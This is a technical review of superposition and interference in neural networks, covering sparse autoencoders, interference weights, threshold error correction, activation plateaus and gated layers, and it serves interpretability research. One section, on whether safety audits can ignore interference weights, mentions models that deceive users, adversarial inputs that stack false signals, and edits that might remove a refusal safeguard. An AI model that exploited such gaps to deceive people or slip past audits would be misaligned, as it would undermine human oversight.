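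Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared random directions with the learned directions in 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of one model. For each matrix, they calculated the cross-talk that remains under the best linear readout and divided it by the lowest value possible for that number of features and dimensions. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The learned matrices scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, so all of them had more cross-talk than the random directions, by up to 20 percent.

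The extra cross-talk mostly reflects what the language model had learned, rather than the autoencoders themselves. When the researchers trained autoencoders by the same recipe on a copy of a model with random weights, the scores fell back to between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all ten layers they compared.

Going by these results, models do not seem to keep behaviors specific by making the average overlap between features unusually small. Some of the overlap may be useful, as with "December" and "Christmas". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) covers 95,206 pairs of directions from 136 autoencoders, with a description of each direction written by a language model. On average, pairs that overlapped more had more similar descriptions.

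### Superposition and scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens partly because interference shrinks.

Their argument starts from a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They controlled how many features the network kept by changing a training setting. When it kept only the most common features, most of the loss came from the ones it had dropped, and the rate at which the loss fell with width depended on how common those dropped features were. When the network kept all the features, the loss came from their overlaps and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. This held for three distributions of feature frequency, although very uneven frequencies made the loss fall faster.

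To test this on the four families of language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = C/m^α + constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width.

The match is suggestive but doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. The explanation works only if the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate, which the researchers expect but did not measure. They also cite a rival theory that predicts 1/m because more parameters average out more noise, though they consider it relevant mainly to models with more parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues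 add that the measurements concern the output head and don't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network. Even if the explanation is right, it covers only average prediction error and doesn't identify which wrong outputs interference produces.

### How the estimate depends on the tool

Tokens are convenient features because their directions are known, but most features that matter for behavior, such as "is in French", are not tokens. For these features, the overlap researchers find depends partly on how they estimate the directions.

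*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often find substantially different features. The results also depend on how many active directions the autoencoder is allowed per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this with 50 artificial features in 40 dimensions, where the correct answer was known. The overlap between the autoencoder's directions changed with this setting and was lowest near the true number of active features, which is unknown for a language model.

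A good score on standard tests doesn't prove that an autoencoder's directions are right. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Then there is the question of which overlaps the data ever bring into play. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

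overlap × how often both are active × the average product of their strengths when both are active.

If the product of two features' strengths averages 1 when both are active, a pair with an overlap of 0.5 that is active together on one token in a thousand has an effective interference of 0.0005. A pair with an overlap of only 0.05 that is active together on a fifth of tokens has an effective interference of 0.01, which is twenty times larger.

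Most pairs of directions are almost never active together. The autoencoders in this study were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M and had 16,384 directions, with about 40 active per token, so the average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. During training, the total squared overlap between directions rose, while the squared effective interference peaked and then fell, so more overlap doesn't always mean more interference. However, these changes happened as the autoencoder trained, not Pythia, so they don't show that language models separate their features in the same way.

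Effective interference was still large. Costa and Tolooshams measured how much of the average squared length of the reconstructed activations came from interactions between different features. For example, if two active features of strength 1 have an overlap of 0.5, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and a third of it comes from the interaction. In autoencoders that used separate directions for reading and writing features, interactions made up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the total when counted without regard to sign. Positive and negative interactions partly canceled, leaving a net share of about 15 to 25 percent. More restrictive designs gave different balances on the same activations. The researchers stress that these numbers don't measure whether the interactions help or harm the model's behavior.

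### Interference weights

Researchers can study what overlaps between features do inside a model by looking at the connections those overlaps create. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that weights are attractive to study because they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But some of these effects are by-products of squeezing many features into few dimensions.

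*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows how this happens in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, of the kind Elhage and colleagues built. Each feature is active on 2 percent of inputs, and the network has to copy all 100 values to its output. A matrix W compresses the features x into h = Wx, and its transpose Wᵀ expands h back to 100 values before the ReLU.

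Multiplying the two matrices gives U = WᵀW, a table of 10,000 effective weights, one from each input feature to each output feature. Perfect copying would require exactly 100 nonzero weights, one from each feature to itself, which is impossible because U passes through only 20 dimensions. If all the feature directions have length one, the overlap bound puts the typical size of the other 9,900 weights at 0.2 or more. These are the interference weights. They carry signals, but they raise the loss or at least don't lower it.

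Olah and colleagues consider two ways to distinguish real weights from interference when a network's correct weights are unknown. Under the first definition, interference is whatever part of a weight would disappear if the network were given enough dimensions for every feature and then trained further. Under the second, a weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss. The definitions don't always agree, because further training in the larger space could also create useful connections that the small network had no room for.

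The researchers also trained a second copy of the toy network with a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data. Real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but an interference weight's size in one copy did not predict its size in the other. This fits the idea that interference weights depend on where training happened to put the feature directions. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match between copies.

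A real but very small language model shows a similar pattern. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer transformer, then calculated how strongly each feature promotes every possible next token. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the distribution of these weights resembles the toy network's, where many interference weights are near zero and the real weights are larger. Weights from two separately trained language models also agreed and disagreed in much the same pattern as those from the two toy networks. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the language model's correct weights and the researchers had to judge which tokens fit each feature.

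### Why small weights cannot simply be dropped

The same language model has a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. This feature's real and interference weights overlap in size, so a researcher can't isolate the real ones by deleting all the small weights, as they could for the Hebrew feature.

Olah and colleagues built a harder toy network to reproduce this. It has 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to combine its inputs according to a random table of connections, rather than copy them. Only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. In the trained network, some interference weights are larger than some real ones. Because real connections are so rare, even a small error rate can produce more false connections than real ones. If 2 percent of the other weights exceeded the cutoff, there would be more than 300 false connections.

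The researchers had to search for settings that produced this pattern, and it disappeared when they trained the network to completion. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern reliably only after freezing the weights that compress the features into 16 dimensions and training the rest. The harder network therefore shows that real and interference weights can overlap in size, but not how often they do in language models.

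Testing each weight directly would avoid the problem of size, but each weight would need its own test over many inputs, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with ten million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Researchers already work with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions, which would mean at least 10¹⁸ connections.

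Other scores take less compute and use how often the two features are active together or how much one contributes to the other on average. But they depend on the text used to calculate them, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that one such score can differ greatly from the original weights. Testing weights one at a time also misses their combined effects. Arora and colleagues instead trained a ranking of all the weights by keeping different numbers of them and measuring the loss. This ranking did better than the simpler scores on the toy network. At some cutoffs, the network even had a lower loss than with all its weights, which is good evidence that the removed weights were harmful.

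Another option is to study the model one prompt at a time rather than all at once. *Circuit Tracing* describes attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. Only the features active on that prompt matter, so most interference weights can be ignored. However, the graph explains only one response and doesn't show what the model would do with a different prompt.

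### Can a safety check ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference weights when judging whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Training builds up connections that lower the loss, so a consistent behavior such as deceiving users should depend on real weights. They are not fully convinced of this, and they ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, with "low confidence throughout".

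The argument is weaker for failures that do not come from a learned habit. Attackers can search for inputs that make many small false signals add up, and some researchers suspect this explains adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. People who edit or steer a model can also activate connections that ordinary inputs rarely use. *Superposition Without Interference?* argues that when directions overlap, changing one feature inevitably affects others. A safety check that ignored interference weights could therefore describe the model's usual behavior correctly but miss how it behaves under attack or after an edit.

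Another problem is that the definition relies on average loss. Suppose a connection matters on one input in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that input by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. Olah and colleagues counted a weight in their toy network as real only if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, so by that cutoff, this connection would count as interference. This is a problem for safety checks, which need to find rare, serious behavior.

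Researchers could settle much of this by removing all the weights they had classified as interference from a trained model, then comparing it with the original on ordinary prompts, rare dangerous requests and deliberate attacks. If both versions behaved alike, including in their failures, a safety check could ignore the removed weights. If some failures disappeared, those failures depended on interference. If an intended safeguard disappeared, such as refusing a dangerous request, either the researchers had misclassified real connections as interference or the safeguard relied on interference.

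Repeating the experiment on models trained from different random seeds would help distinguish accidents from learned behavior, but agreement between seeds would not prove that a behavior was learned. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in which interference patterns carried over from one model to another, so two models can share a failure that neither learned as a useful behavior.

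## Do thresholds and error correction remove interference?

Switch-like responses let cells ignore weak signals. A neural network can do something similar with a ReLU and a negative bias, a constant that lowers a unit's input before the ReLU acts on it. With a bias of −θ, the unit outputs

max(0, x − θ),

so it stays at zero until x exceeds the threshold θ. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have a bias on every output, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) credits their ReLU with suppressing small interference between overlapping features.

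The ReLU's threshold differs from a cell's in two ways. A Hill response with an exponent of 2 still lets through about 1 percent of its maximum when x is a tenth of the half-maximum level, whereas a ReLU lets through nothing below θ. Above the threshold, the Hill response levels off, so small errors in a strong signal barely change the output. The ReLU has no ceiling and subtracts θ from every input that passes, so although it can remove interference from features that should be off, it distorts the values of features that should be on.

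### The pentagon

Five features in a plane show what a threshold can and can't do. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, as in a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and all other pairs overlap by −0.81. The table gives the readouts of features 1 to 5, numbered around the pentagon, when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Readouts before the threshold | Readouts after a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU |
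|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbors) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbors) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU alone would remove the negative cross-talk, but the two neighbors would still read 0.31. The bias lowers them to 0 but also reduces the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. Weaker features lose a larger share of their value, and a feature with a strength below 0.31 reads 0. A later layer could multiply everything by 1.45 to bring 0.69 back to 1, but a feature with a strength of 0.5 would then read about 0.28, and two neighboring features that are both active at full strength would read 1.45 each.

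If two neighboring features are active, their cross-talk exactly offsets the bias and both values come out right. If two non-neighbors are active, they nearly cancel each other, so both read as zero after the threshold, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.31. No other bias would help, because the false readout (0.62) was already larger than the true ones (0.19) before the threshold.

How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, exactly two non-neighbors are active on about 1 percent of inputs. The network correctly identifies the active features on nearly all other inputs.

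### Why deep networks need repeated cleaning

Thresholds work better when a network only has to detect whether each feature is on or off. Borobia and colleagues distinguish this from recovering each feature's strength. With more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover every strength exactly. But if every feature is either 0 or 1 and the total cross-talk on each readout stays below one half, a threshold at one half identifies the active features without error.

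This matters most in deep networks, where the output of one layer is the input of the next. Suppose a neuron computes whether two features are both on, a logical AND:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

An AND neuron should output 0 when x₁ is on and x₂ is off. But if cross-talk makes both readouts 0.1 too high, the neuron receives 1.1 and 0.1 and outputs 0.2. An AND neuron in the second layer whose inputs are both 0.2 too high can output 0.4, and one in the third layer whose inputs are both 0.4 too high can output 0.8, which is close to the value of a fully active feature.

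Hänni and colleagues worked out how a network could avoid this while computing in superposition, that is, computing more functions than it has neurons. Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on, so a single neuron's firing doesn't identify which two. To compute the AND of a particular pair, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both features. If both features are on, all these neurons fire. Otherwise, other active features make only a few of them fire, so the average is small.

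The averages still contain small errors, so the design follows each working layer with a cleaning layer. This layer assigns every feature a random set of neurons, reads each feature, and writes +1 or −1 to the neurons in its set. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding function is a staircase made from ReLUs, and one of its steps is

step(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)].

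The step is 0 when x is below 1/3, 1 when x is above 2/3, and rises linearly in between. Unlike a single ReLU, it has a ceiling, so it corrects values near 1 as well as values near 0. In this respect it resembles a very steep cellular switch. A Hill response would need an exponent of about 8 to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum over the same relative range.

Rounding removes small errors and shrinks moderate ones, but it makes large ones worse. When the correct readout is 0, a readout of 0.3 becomes 0, 0.4 becomes 0.2, and 0.6 becomes 0.8. Rounding also can't detect a collision between two active features that share a neuron. If one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, the neuron incorrectly stays at 0, and rounding doesn't change it because 0 is already a whole number. The design tolerates such collisions because each feature has many neurons and two active features usually share few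 of them.

### How many features a layer can handle

The need to keep errors small enough for rounding limits how many features a network can use. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, suppose a layer has d neurons and m features, few of them active. Each feature has about √d neurons, so each neuron serves about m/√d features. If every readout has an error of size ε with a random sign, the errors reaching one neuron add up to roughly

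ε · √(m/√d),

and this has to stay below 1/3. The previous cleaning layer leaves errors of about 1/√d. Putting that in for ε shows that m can't be much larger than d^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten thousand neurons could handle a million features, through as many layers as the task needs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a design that needs fewer neurons. It also gives each feature a random set of neurons and reads the feature by averaging over them. An inactive feature's average is small because its neurons rarely overlap with those of active features. Thresholding then restores every value to exactly 0 or 1 before the next stage, so no error carries over. The number of neurons grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of features, so by the same rough arithmetic as before, ten thousand neurons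 could handle up to a hundred million features.

They also proved that no design can do much better. A network that can be set up for any task of this kind needs enough parameters to specify the task, which takes on the order of m log m bits for m output features. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n features. Allowing mistakes on some inputs doesn't remove the limit. The number of features that n neurons can merely represent grows exponentially with n, so a model could have room to store many more features than it could compute with.

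Neither design realistically describes a language model. Both assume true-or-false features, and Adler and Shavit's basic design allows only two active features per input. Extending it to v active features multiplies the width by a factor that includes 2^v, which is a 31-digit number when v is 100. That much width hasn't been proven necessary, so models may have a method that needs less. There is some evidence that ordinary training can find parts of the design. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small trained networks using one of its main techniques, which sends both inputs of an AND to the same set of neurons.

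### Average errors and worst-case failure

The designs above show that thresholds can work if the layer is wide enough. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a single layer must be. They gave m features random directions, activated k of them at random, and used a threshold unit to compute the AND of each pair. Each unit adds the readouts of its two features. Without cross-talk, the sum would be 2 if both features are on and 1 if only one is, so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

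They considered two standards of reliability. One requires the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the other requires the probability that every output is correct to approach 1. When active features are extremely rare, the layer needs the following number of dimensions.

| Standard | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors approaches zero | 16k log m | 4k log m |
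| All outputs are probably correct | 8k log m | 2k log m |

The average number of errors is the harder standard to meet. Many units use the same readouts, so one inactive feature with an unusually high readout can cause an error in every pair that combines it with an active feature. Even if such readouts are very rare, they can cause enough errors to dominate the average. In one extreme case, with far more features than any real model, all 4,096 simulated networks were entirely correct, but the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors. A low error rate on ordinary tests therefore doesn't rule out rare inputs on which many outputs fail together.

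Setting the threshold closer to 2 also helps, because inactive features vastly outnumber active ones and so produce the largest false signals. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, a threshold chosen this way made every output correct in 3,984 of 4,096 simulations, while a threshold of 1.5 at the same width did so in only 2 simulations.

The differences are much smaller at sizes closer to those of language models. For a million features with a hundred active, the full versions of the four formulas give between about 21,000 and 29,000 dimensions. These are leading-order estimates, and a language model doesn't need to compute the AND of every pair, so the figures indicate only the rough scale.

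All of this assumes that the active features are random. An adversary who chooses them based on the feature directions can make them all push the same readout in the same direction. The cross-talk then grows in proportion to k instead of √k, so the layer needs on the order of k² log m dimensions instead of k log m.

Borobia and colleagues looked for a worst-case limit of this kind in the 40 published weight matrices they had compared with random directions. For each matrix, they calculated how many features could be active before at least one feature became impossible to recover reliably with any weighted sum and threshold. All 40 matrices reached this point earlier than random directions of the same number and dimension, by 4 to 40 active features. The calculation allows the least favorable combination of feature strengths, which may never occur in real text. It shows that a threshold can't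 guarantee correct readouts for these matrices, but not that the readouts are often wrong.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If language models use error correction, a small random change to their activations should have little effect on the output. A random direction overlaps slightly with many features, so the change adds a little to each readout, and thresholds should remove most of it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They took an activation vector from an early layer and rotated it toward a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This plateau was missing when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

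They also reported that rotating an activation toward another real activation affected the output sooner than rotating it toward a random vector. That fits error correction, because the difference between two real activations should be concentrated in a few hundred features, and each of those would reach its threshold earlier. In September 2024, however, they added a note that they had become less confident in this result. Follow-up work by Lee and Heimersheim suggested that much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

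The plateaus have other possible explanations. A commenter on the report argued that the results should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, even without superposition. The reply was that the results still seem to require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that theories of superposition predict. Another possibility, raised in the report, is that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that ordinary text never produces.

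### Does error correction favor feature directions?

A useful correction mechanism has to be selective, because a model that ignored every small change equally would also ignore weak but real features. A model with a selective mechanism should respond more readily to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

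They estimated feature directions from contrasting prompts. For example, the direction for French is the average difference between the activations for French sentences and for their English translations. The 33 directions covered ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and 14 other contrasts such as gender, wealth and verb tense. They rotated activations in an early layer toward each of two directions and toward mixtures of the two. Each time, they marked the edge of the plateau as the angle at which activations near the end of the model had changed by a set amount.

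To compare mixtures with single directions, let a and b be the parts of the change that lie along the two directions. Measure each in units of the change that reaches the edge of the plateau by itself. The researchers modeled the edge as the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

and fitted the exponent p. If p is 2, the curve is a circle and only the total size of the change matters. If p is larger, the curve bulges outward, so a mixture has to be larger than a single-direction change to have the same effect. For an equal mixture, the required size is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. That is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3, and at most 1.41, when each direction has a completely independent threshold.

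An exponent above 2 allows the model's sensitivity to have a separate peak for each feature even when there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition. With p = 2, a single quadratic formula gives the sensitivity in every direction, and this formula describes an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid has only as many axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't have a separate peak for each of a much larger number of features.

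The results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for a large effect on later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
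| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The autoencoder directions behaved like the directions from contrasting prompts. The last three rows are controls. The most informative control uses differences between unrelated activations, because this repeats the contrasting-prompt method without a shared concept. Its exponent was close to 2. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrasting-prompt directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. In all six models, and under various changes to the method, the average exponent for contrasting prompts stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The evidence for autoencoder and MELBO directions is weaker, because the researchers tested autoencoder directions only in Gemma and the interval for MELBO overlaps with those of all three controls.

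The effect is consistent but small. At the typical exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5 percent larger than a single-direction change. Errors in the estimated directions could be hiding a larger effect. The researchers ran the same test on a small artificial network that removes noise from known features, and found exponents between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions that overlapped the true ones by only about 0.8, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in the language models. The small network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so this result shows only that estimation errors could explain the low exponents in language models.

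Other explanations remain. Training might make models robust to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition. Real activations might occupy a limited region of the space, and later layers might pull stray activations back toward it without treating features separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in preliminary work that searching for directions with a high exponent finds some that don't behave like features, so a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature.

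The test used artificial changes to the activations and did not measure how much naturally occurring interference the models remove. The researchers also had to leave out 210 of the 528 possible pairs of contrasting-prompt directions, because the method distorts directions that overlap by 0.1 or more. The test therefore provides little evidence about features with similar directions, where confusion might be most likely.

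### Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

Studying small networks avoids the problem of unknown features, but researchers disagree about what these networks are doing. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per feature. Their network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this compressed computation and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

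Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the setup. The network stored its 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. There was enough room to keep them all at right angles, but random directions overlap slightly, so each feature arrived at the output with some cross-talk from the others. To reach its target, the layer of neurons had to produce

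ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the table M contains the cross-talk to cancel. When the researchers set M to zero, the network did no better than one that ignored half the features. The advantage grew as they made M larger, up to a point. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without M. They didn't fully work out how the network used M, but these tests are strong evidence that the better score depended on it.

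A month later, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), by the same authors as the exponent study, reported a version that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the source of M and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss). Under squared error, missing one feature by 0.5 adds as much to the loss as missing 25 features by 0.1. Under L⁴, it adds as much as missing 625 features by 0.1, so being slightly wrong about every feature is better than being completely wrong about half of them. The network still learned 50 features and ignored the other 50 when trained with squared error, but with L⁴ it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 26 times lower than that of the best network the paper considered that doesn't use superposition.

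Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how the network works. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these combinations identify the features, they moved the activations produced by one feature to another feature's neurons. The second feature then had the largest output in every case they tried. They also built networks by hand with similar combinations. When the combinations shared few neurons, the best of these networks had a loss only about 12 percent higher than the trained network's.

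The network limits interference in two ways. It has no biases, but each feature slightly lowers the input to neurons outside its combination, so the ReLU keeps those neurons at zero. The network also outputs an active feature at only about 81 percent of its correct value, which reduces the false signals it causes in the many inactive features by the same proportion. The bias in the pentagon also makes active features come out too small, but it subtracts a fixed amount and therefore affects weak features most.

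Borobia and colleagues also compared the two losses in a separate set of small networks. The cross-talk between features was within 0.02 percent of the lowest possible value under L⁴ loss, but 19 to 32 times that value under squared error.

These results show that training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the training objective. Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to minimize the fourth power of an error, so it isn't clear which result applies better to them. The L⁴ network also has only one layer of neurons, so errors can't accumulate across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would develop anything like the cleaning layers that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Heimersheim also co-wrote the original compressed-computation study, its critique, and the studies of plateaus and exponents, so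 much of this evidence still needs independent replication.

### How far the parallel with cells goes

Thresholds suppress small false signals in both cells and networks, but they don't make either system fully specific on their own. Cells also need an insulating mechanism that first makes the true signal larger than the false ones. In a network, the different feature directions provide this separation. When only one feature of the pentagon is active, its readout is 3.2 times as large as the strongest false readout, and the bias removes the false signal. But when two non-neighboring features are active, the false readout is 3.2 times as large as the true ones, so the same bias removes the true signals instead.

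In both systems, increasing specificity can also reduce signal strength. In the scaffold model of Haney and colleagues, weakening the signal improved specificity but left very little of the correct output. The L⁴ network loses much less, about a fifth of each output.

Networks benefit from being able to apply thresholds to thousands of different weighted sums over many layers. But a threshold responds only to the size of a signal. If interference makes "is in French" read 0.6 in an English sentence, and a real but weak French signal reads 0.4 in another sentence, no threshold on that readout can accept the real signal and reject the false one.

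## Do gates and inhibition decide which signals pass?

A threshold that blocks a false French signal of 0.6 also blocks a real one of 0.4, but a second signal can help. Suppose the network also has a readout for "the previous word is French", which is 0.1 in the English sentence and 0.9 in the French one. Multiplying the two readouts gives 0.06 for the false signal and 0.36 for the real one, so a threshold of 0.2 blocks the false signal and passes the real one.

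Two of the mechanisms that insulate pathways in cells also work by multiplication. In the model of Haney and colleagues, another signal sets a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the pathway's own drive. In coincidence detection, X's own signal raises this factor, so the X output is scaled down unless that signal is present. In cross-pathway inhibition, the X output lowers the factor, so Y output forms more slowly as the X output grows.

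### Gated feed-forward layers

An ordinary feed-forward neuron takes one weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a ReLU or a similar function. In many current language models, each neuron instead takes two weighted sums and multiplies them, which makes it a gate. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the formula for the usual version, called SwiGLU:

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x).

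Here x is the residual stream, W_gate and W_up are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Swish(z) is z·σ(z), where the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A third table of weights turns h into the layer's output. The older gated linear unit (GLU) uses σ in place of Swish.

A neuron that multiplies its two inputs increases the ratio of a strong true signal to a weak false one. If both inputs carry a false signal of 0.2, the output is 0.04. If both carry a true signal of 1, the output is 1. The true signal is 5 times as large as the false one before the multiplication and 25 times as large after it. Unlike the bias in the pentagon, the multiplication doesn't reduce a true signal at full strength, although it does shrink a signal of 0.5 to 0.25.

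The result depends on the exact gate:

| Gate | Output for two false signals of 0.2 | Output for two true signals of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplication | 0.04 | 1 | 25 |
| SwiGLU | 0.022 | 0.73 | 33 |
| GLU | 0.11 | 0.73 | 6.6 |
| GLU with a steeper gate, σ(10z − 5) | 0.0095 | 0.99 | 105 |

The plain GLU does badly because σ(0) is 0.5, so its gate is half open when it receives no signal. A network can fix this by learning larger weights and a negative bias, as in the last row. SwiGLU leaks because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs. If both weighted sums are −1, the neuron outputs 0.27, as if it had detected something.

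Even a gate that multiplies its inputs perfectly can let interference through in two ways. First, if one input is truly active and the other has a false reading of 0.2, the output is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, no better than without the gate. Second, the same active feature can disturb both inputs. "Mentions Paris" could do this, since its direction may overlap with those of several features related to France. In the earlier rough estimate for a model with a million features, about 1,350 inactive features had a false reading above 0.3. If the model has a million gates, each with two inputs whose errors are independent, both inputs would exceed 0.3 in only about two gates. But if the same active feature disturbs both inputs equally, the number goes back up to about 1,350.

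These calculations show that gates could remove false signals, but not whether they do so in trained models. The usual explanation for SwiGLU's success is that it lets a layer compute more complicated functions, which has nothing to do with interference. To test whether it also removes false signals, researchers could choose a feature with a known meaning and, on inputs where that feature is absent, measure the false signal on each side of the gates that respond to it. They would also measure how often the two errors occur together. If the errors mostly coincide, the gates provide little protection.

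### Gates on attention heads

An attention layer has several units called heads, each of which copies a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to copy something. Models often handle this by putting much of the weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that can shut off an attention head's output. The gate multiplies each number in the output by a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current token's residual stream. They compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives some results for the larger model after 400 billion tokens of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

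| Change to the attention layers | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.026 |
| Gate on each head's output | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| Gate on the information from each earlier token, set by that token | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| Gate on each head's output, limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 5.900 |
| Gate on each head's output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| Normalization of each head's output, without a gate | – | 5.847 |

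The best gate was nearly closed most of the time. It reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Gates that could not close, or that did not depend on the input, helped less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate filters out information that is irrelevant to the current token. This would make it a coincidence detector, because information would pass only if it were both available in the context and relevant to the current token.

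But the normalization in the last row blocks nothing, and it still gave about two thirds of the improvement. The researchers attribute this part of the gain to the nonlinear step that both changes insert between two linear ones. They measured performance, how far the gates closed and where attention went, but not interference between features. The gates could therefore be blocking real but useless information rather than false readings. Reading known features from the heads' outputs just before and after the gate would show whether it removes false readings more than true ones.

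### Routers that switch whole blocks

A mixture-of-experts model gates whole blocks of neurons. It replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight. The weight is exactly 0 for every expert that the router does not choose, so these gates don't leak.

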